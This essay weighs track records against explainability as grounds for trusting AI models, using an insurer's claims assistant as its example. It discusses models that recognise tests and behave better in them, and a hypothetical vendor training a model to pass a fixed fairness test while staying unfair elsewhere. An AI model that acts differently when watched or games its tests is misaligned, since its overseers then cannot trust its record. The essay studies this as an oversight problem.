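Philosophers have a more general version of the argument. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) argue that scientists can be justified in believing the results of a computer simulation with far too many steps for anyone to check, if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They call this view computational reliabilism.

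It builds on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a reliable espresso machine that makes a good cup today is more likely to make another tomorrow than an unreliable machine that made one by luck. People can be justified in expecting that second good cup without taking the reliable machine apart.

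In Goldman's theory, a person can be justified in relying on a reliable process without showing that it is reliable. Durán and Formanek also require the person to show this, because scientists have to defend their methods. The insurer's check of 1,000 letters, for example, would justify relying on the model only if the insurer had good reason to think its staff read the dates correctly.

Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence for reliability. The first combines verification, which checks that a program correctly carries out its mathematical model, with validation, which compares the program's results with real-world measurements. The second, robustness analysis, checks whether substantially different models give the same result. The third is a history of successes and failures. The fourth is expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak by itself.

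The theory is about simulations, although Durán and Formanek think much of it extends to other uses of computers if suitable methods exist. Some of those methods are missing for language models. Verification, for example, needs a specification to check the program against, such as the written model that an epidemic simulation starts from. Nobody has written down a procedure that a language model should follow to read a letter about a leaking pipe.

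Robustness analysis is easier. Durán and Formanek describe researchers who compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy that were built very differently. The insurer could similarly submit each letter to models from three developers and treat disagreement as a warning. Agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems, because the models may share a flaw.

The insurer therefore has to depend mostly on validation and the model's record. Durán and Formanek say that a process that is reliable in one situation is very likely to be reliable in a similar one, all else being equal. A good record on one task is no reason to expect good results on a different task.

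### Is running the model enough?

Shen (2022) claims in *Trust in AI* that being able to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for trust, while interpretability is neither.

Shen points out that people always trust a system to do something in particular, and calls a precise statement of this a contract. The insurer's contract might require the model to record the right starting date for at least 98 percent of its customers' letters. To predict whether the model will fulfil the contract, people collect what Shen calls behavior certificates, which are pieces of evidence, each with a conclusion about how the model behaves. Anyone who can run the model on whatever inputs they like can test it directly against the contract, so they don't need to look inside it.

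To show that interpretability isn't sufficient, Shen considers someone who can read a model but can't run it. Reading may be enough for a short program, but software engineers don't trust a long one until they have tested it. The computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned that he had only proved some code correct, not tried it. Similarly, a drug must go through trials, however convincing the theory behind it. Shen concludes that on many real problems, people have to run the model.

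This second part of the argument is convincing. An engineer who found the first-date rule inside the insurer's model would still want to try it on some letters before relying on the discovery.

The first part depends on Shen's description of an AI model as a deterministic tool without memory, which always gives the same output for the same input. Randomness isn't a serious problem for this description, because the random numbers can count as part of the input. But a deterministic model can behave well on every input that looks like a test and badly on the rest. Testers who can run the model at will would discover this only if they could write inputs that the model can't distinguish from real ones.

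The insurer also has to know what to put in the contract, and it can't test for unfairness to timid customers until somebody has thought of it. Shen acknowledges that interpretability has an advantage here, because it can reveal a fault with little or no data, before anyone has defined what the model should do. For example, researchers found that an image classifier used spoons to recognise chocolate sauce, so they could predict that it would fail on pictures of sauce without a spoon.

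Shen thinks such discoveries are better at showing that a model will fail than that it will succeed. That is a large concession, because a flaw nobody thought to test for is the main reason to worry about a model with a good record. Even if interpretability isn't needed to confirm that a model does a well-defined job, it may still be very useful for finding out what else the model does.

### Approximate explanations and partial views

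In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should make high-stakes decisions with interpretable models, instead of using black boxes and explaining them afterwards. Her reason, which Shen quotes, is that an explanation can't be perfectly faithful to the original model, because if it were, it "would equal the original model". Suppose an explanation program matched the insurer's assistant in 95 percent of refusals. One refused customer in twenty would get a reason that didn't fit the decision, and she couldn't tell. If the program matched the assistant every time, the insurer could use it instead of the assistant.

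This is a strong argument against approximate explanations, but not against relying on a good record, which requires no explanation. Shen and Rudin disagree more about which model to choose. Shen accepts that transparent models work well for some important tasks, such as predicting whether offenders will reoffend, but says that the best models for many other tasks are opaque. Shen considers an opaque model more trustworthy if it fulfils the contract clearly better.

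The insurer can partly follow both. It can take Rudin's advice for the decision, because written rules can compare a date with a policy. It probably can't follow that advice for reading the letters, because no transparent model is likely to read them nearly as well as a language model.

Finale Doshi-Velez, a computer scientist at Harvard who spoke alongside Babic, worries about what people infer from seeing part of a model. The Schwartz Reisman Institute reports that she compares this to photographing a small piece of ground, which may look flat even though it is part of a mountain. It is therefore hard to guarantee from a partial view what process a model followed, especially when somebody benefits from misleading the observer.

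If the insurer's supervisor always tests for unfairness with the same 200 pairs of confident and hesitant letters, a vendor who knows this could train its assistant to treat the two letters in each pair equally and leave the rest of its behaviour unchanged. The assistant would then pass the test even if it still treated other hesitant letters unfairly.

Doshi-Velez's objection concerns partial views of how a model makes decisions. Test results are also a partial view, so her objection applies to a good test record too, unless the tests are a random sample of real use and nobody has prepared the model for them. However, she and Babic agree that people currently place too much value on mechanistic explanations.

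### What 10,000 successes prove

Even a perfect record on a random sample leaves room for failures, and a simple formula gives the amount. Suppose a model has the same probability *p* of failing on each use, and one failure doesn't make another more or less likely. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record can't rule out with 95 percent confidence, we set this probability to 5 percent:

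(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

For large *n*, the solution is very close to *p* = 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. With 10,000 trials, *p* is about 0.0003, or 0.03 percent. If the true failure rate were higher than that, 10,000 trials without a failure would occur less than 5 percent of the time.

A model that many companies rent might handle 1,000,000 requests a day. At a failure rate of 0.03 percent, 300 of them would fail. The true number may be zero, but 10,000 trials without a failure can't rule out 300. To reduce this upper bound to one failure a day, the developer would need about 3,000,000 trials without a failure. If one of the 10,000 trials did fail, the bound would rise to about 474 failures a day.

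The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the insurer reached 10,000 by submitting each of 500 claims 20 times. If the assistant's mistakes depend almost entirely on the claim, the repeats add almost nothing, and the insurer effectively has 500 trials. The bound is then about 0.6 percent, or 6,000 failures per million requests. Reviewers also have to recognise each failure, because a wrongful refusal that they accept counts as a success.

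Even a correctly calculated bound applies only to requests like those in the trials. Shen describes early medical models whose developers tested them on data from one hospital and wrongly concluded that they would work at another. Suppose that after a change in the weather, 2 percent of the letters describe a kind of damage missing from the trials, and the model misreads half of those. Then 1 percent of all letters go wrong, or 10,000 per million instead of 300. The insurer can guard against this by comparing new letters with those in the trials, and by repeating the trials when the letters change or the developer updates the model.

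### When the model recognises a test

The bound also holds only if the model behaves the same way in trials as it does with customers. Suppose a model recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those. Only 1,000 of its 10,000 trials then sample its ordinary behaviour, so the bound rises to 0.3 percent, or 3,000 failures a day. If it recognises every test, the trials set no bound. The tester usually doesn't know how many tests the model recognises.

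Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether somebody needed the output for a real task or wanted to measure the model's performance. A transcript's score was the share of answers classifying it as a test.

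The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. For each of the three commercial developers, the newest model tested outperformed the older ones. These developers have since released stronger models, which may do better still.

Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on how often models would detect a test without being asked. That is reasonable only if the models answered honestly, which nobody has established. The transcripts of real use came from public sources and may not resemble a company's traffic. The models' judgments also depended partly on which model had written a transcript. Every model the researchers compared rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use.

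A model can also recognise a test without acting on that recognition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Nayan and colleagues' finding that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it vary independently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites two results that suggest models often don't act on it. In one, models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. In the other, only 5 of 25 models had compliance rates that differed by more than 1 percentage point depending on whether they thought their answers were observed. However, some misbehaviour became modestly more common in Claude Opus 4.6 when Anthropic suppressed its recognition of tests.

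When a model recognises a test, the result may still be right, but the tester needs separate evidence that the model behaves the same way with real users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. The insurer is better placed than most evaluators because it can replay last year's letters, which customers wrote about real leaks.

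### Can a human supervisor do without reasons?

Data Privacy Brasil's *AI Explainability*, which republishes an article by *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group, reports that 77 percent of their 2025 panel of 30 experts disagreed or strongly disagreed that effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability. On this view, a company that can't explain its system can't make up for that by having a person watch over it.

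The panelists' main argument for explainability was that people can't oversee what they don't understand. Sameer Gupta of DBS Bank warned that without insight into how a system reaches its conclusions, human involvement becomes a rubber stamp. Another panelist thought adding oversight might even increase the need for explanations. Some panelists doubted explainability itself. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management called it "a fallacy" because AI systems have become so complex. Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute said explanation sometimes isn't possible, and that strong oversight and expertise are then critical.

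The 77 percent figure reflects the opinions of a small, selected panel, so the argument about rubber stamps matters more than the number. That argument is most convincing when the supervisor has no other way to judge the output. A claims handler who has the customer's letter can check when the leak began without knowing how the model found the date. If the model predicts that the customer is committing fraud, the handler has nothing comparable to check, so she can only agree or guess.

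*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026) adds that introducing a more accurate system can make overall outcomes worse when people can't oversee it properly or hold anyone accountable. If that is right, even someone who cares only about results has a reason to want explanations.

Explanations don't reliably make people better supervisors. Stanford HAI describes experiments in which Microsoft Research asked people to predict the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. When an apartment was unusual, for example because it had more bathrooms than bedrooms, people who could see the model's calculations were more likely to follow its bad prediction than people who couldn't.

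A newer experiment offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports that people caught 16.2 percent of an AI system's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation, and 37.5 percent when it gave only an estimate of how likely it was to be right. The researchers later revised their paper to say that the differences between the four kinds of help they compared weren't statistically significant (*p* = 0.055). They now conclude that no single kind of help works for every task.

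People may also prefer not to know why an AI system reached its conclusion. Alex Chan of Harvard Business School had participants review $10,000 loan applications as loan officers. Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026) reports that they often chose not to see why an AI system had rated one applicant as riskier than another, although the explanation might have revealed that race or gender played a part. They were more likely to skip the explanation when their bonuses depended on repayment. A claims handler whose bonus depends on closing files would have a similar incentive, so giving her explanations might change little unless the insurer also rewarded careful review.

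### Where each argument holds

The insurer's date reader is a good candidate for trust based on its track record alone. The task is narrow, the letters change slowly, and staff can tell whether a date is right. If the insurer shows each customer the recorded date before it decides, she can easily correct a mistake.

An assistant that refuses claims by itself is a much worse candidate for trust without understanding, even if it makes fewer mistakes. In principle a customer can get a wrongful refusal reversed by appealing, but she first has to suspect that it is wrong. If she never appeals, the refusal stands. A mistake is therefore reversible in practice only if the people it affects can notice it. To notice it, they usually need a reason they can check, which the law may also require.

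High stakes alone don't rule out trust without understanding. Shen points out that doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and that aircraft use collision systems that operate without human intervention. But the designers of those machines know how they work, so a doctor who uses one is relying on the designers' understanding. Nobody has that understanding of a large language model, so trust in it has to depend more on its record. The higher the stakes, the larger and more realistic the trials need to be. If a single failure could be catastrophic, no practical number of trials may be enough.

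When the use of a system keeps changing, knowing why the system works becomes more valuable, because that knowledge can apply to cases no trial included. A company that can't get that knowledge can still limit the system to the uses it has tested, which is often cheaper.

A system's track record is least trustworthy when the system might work against the test. If it recognises trials and behaves better in them, more trials of the same kind add almost no evidence about how it behaves elsewhere. A complete account of its computation would solve this problem, but Doshi-Velez warns that partial views can miss the process that matters. In such cases, neither the record nor the available explanations justify much trust, and the developer has better grounds for restricting what the system can do.
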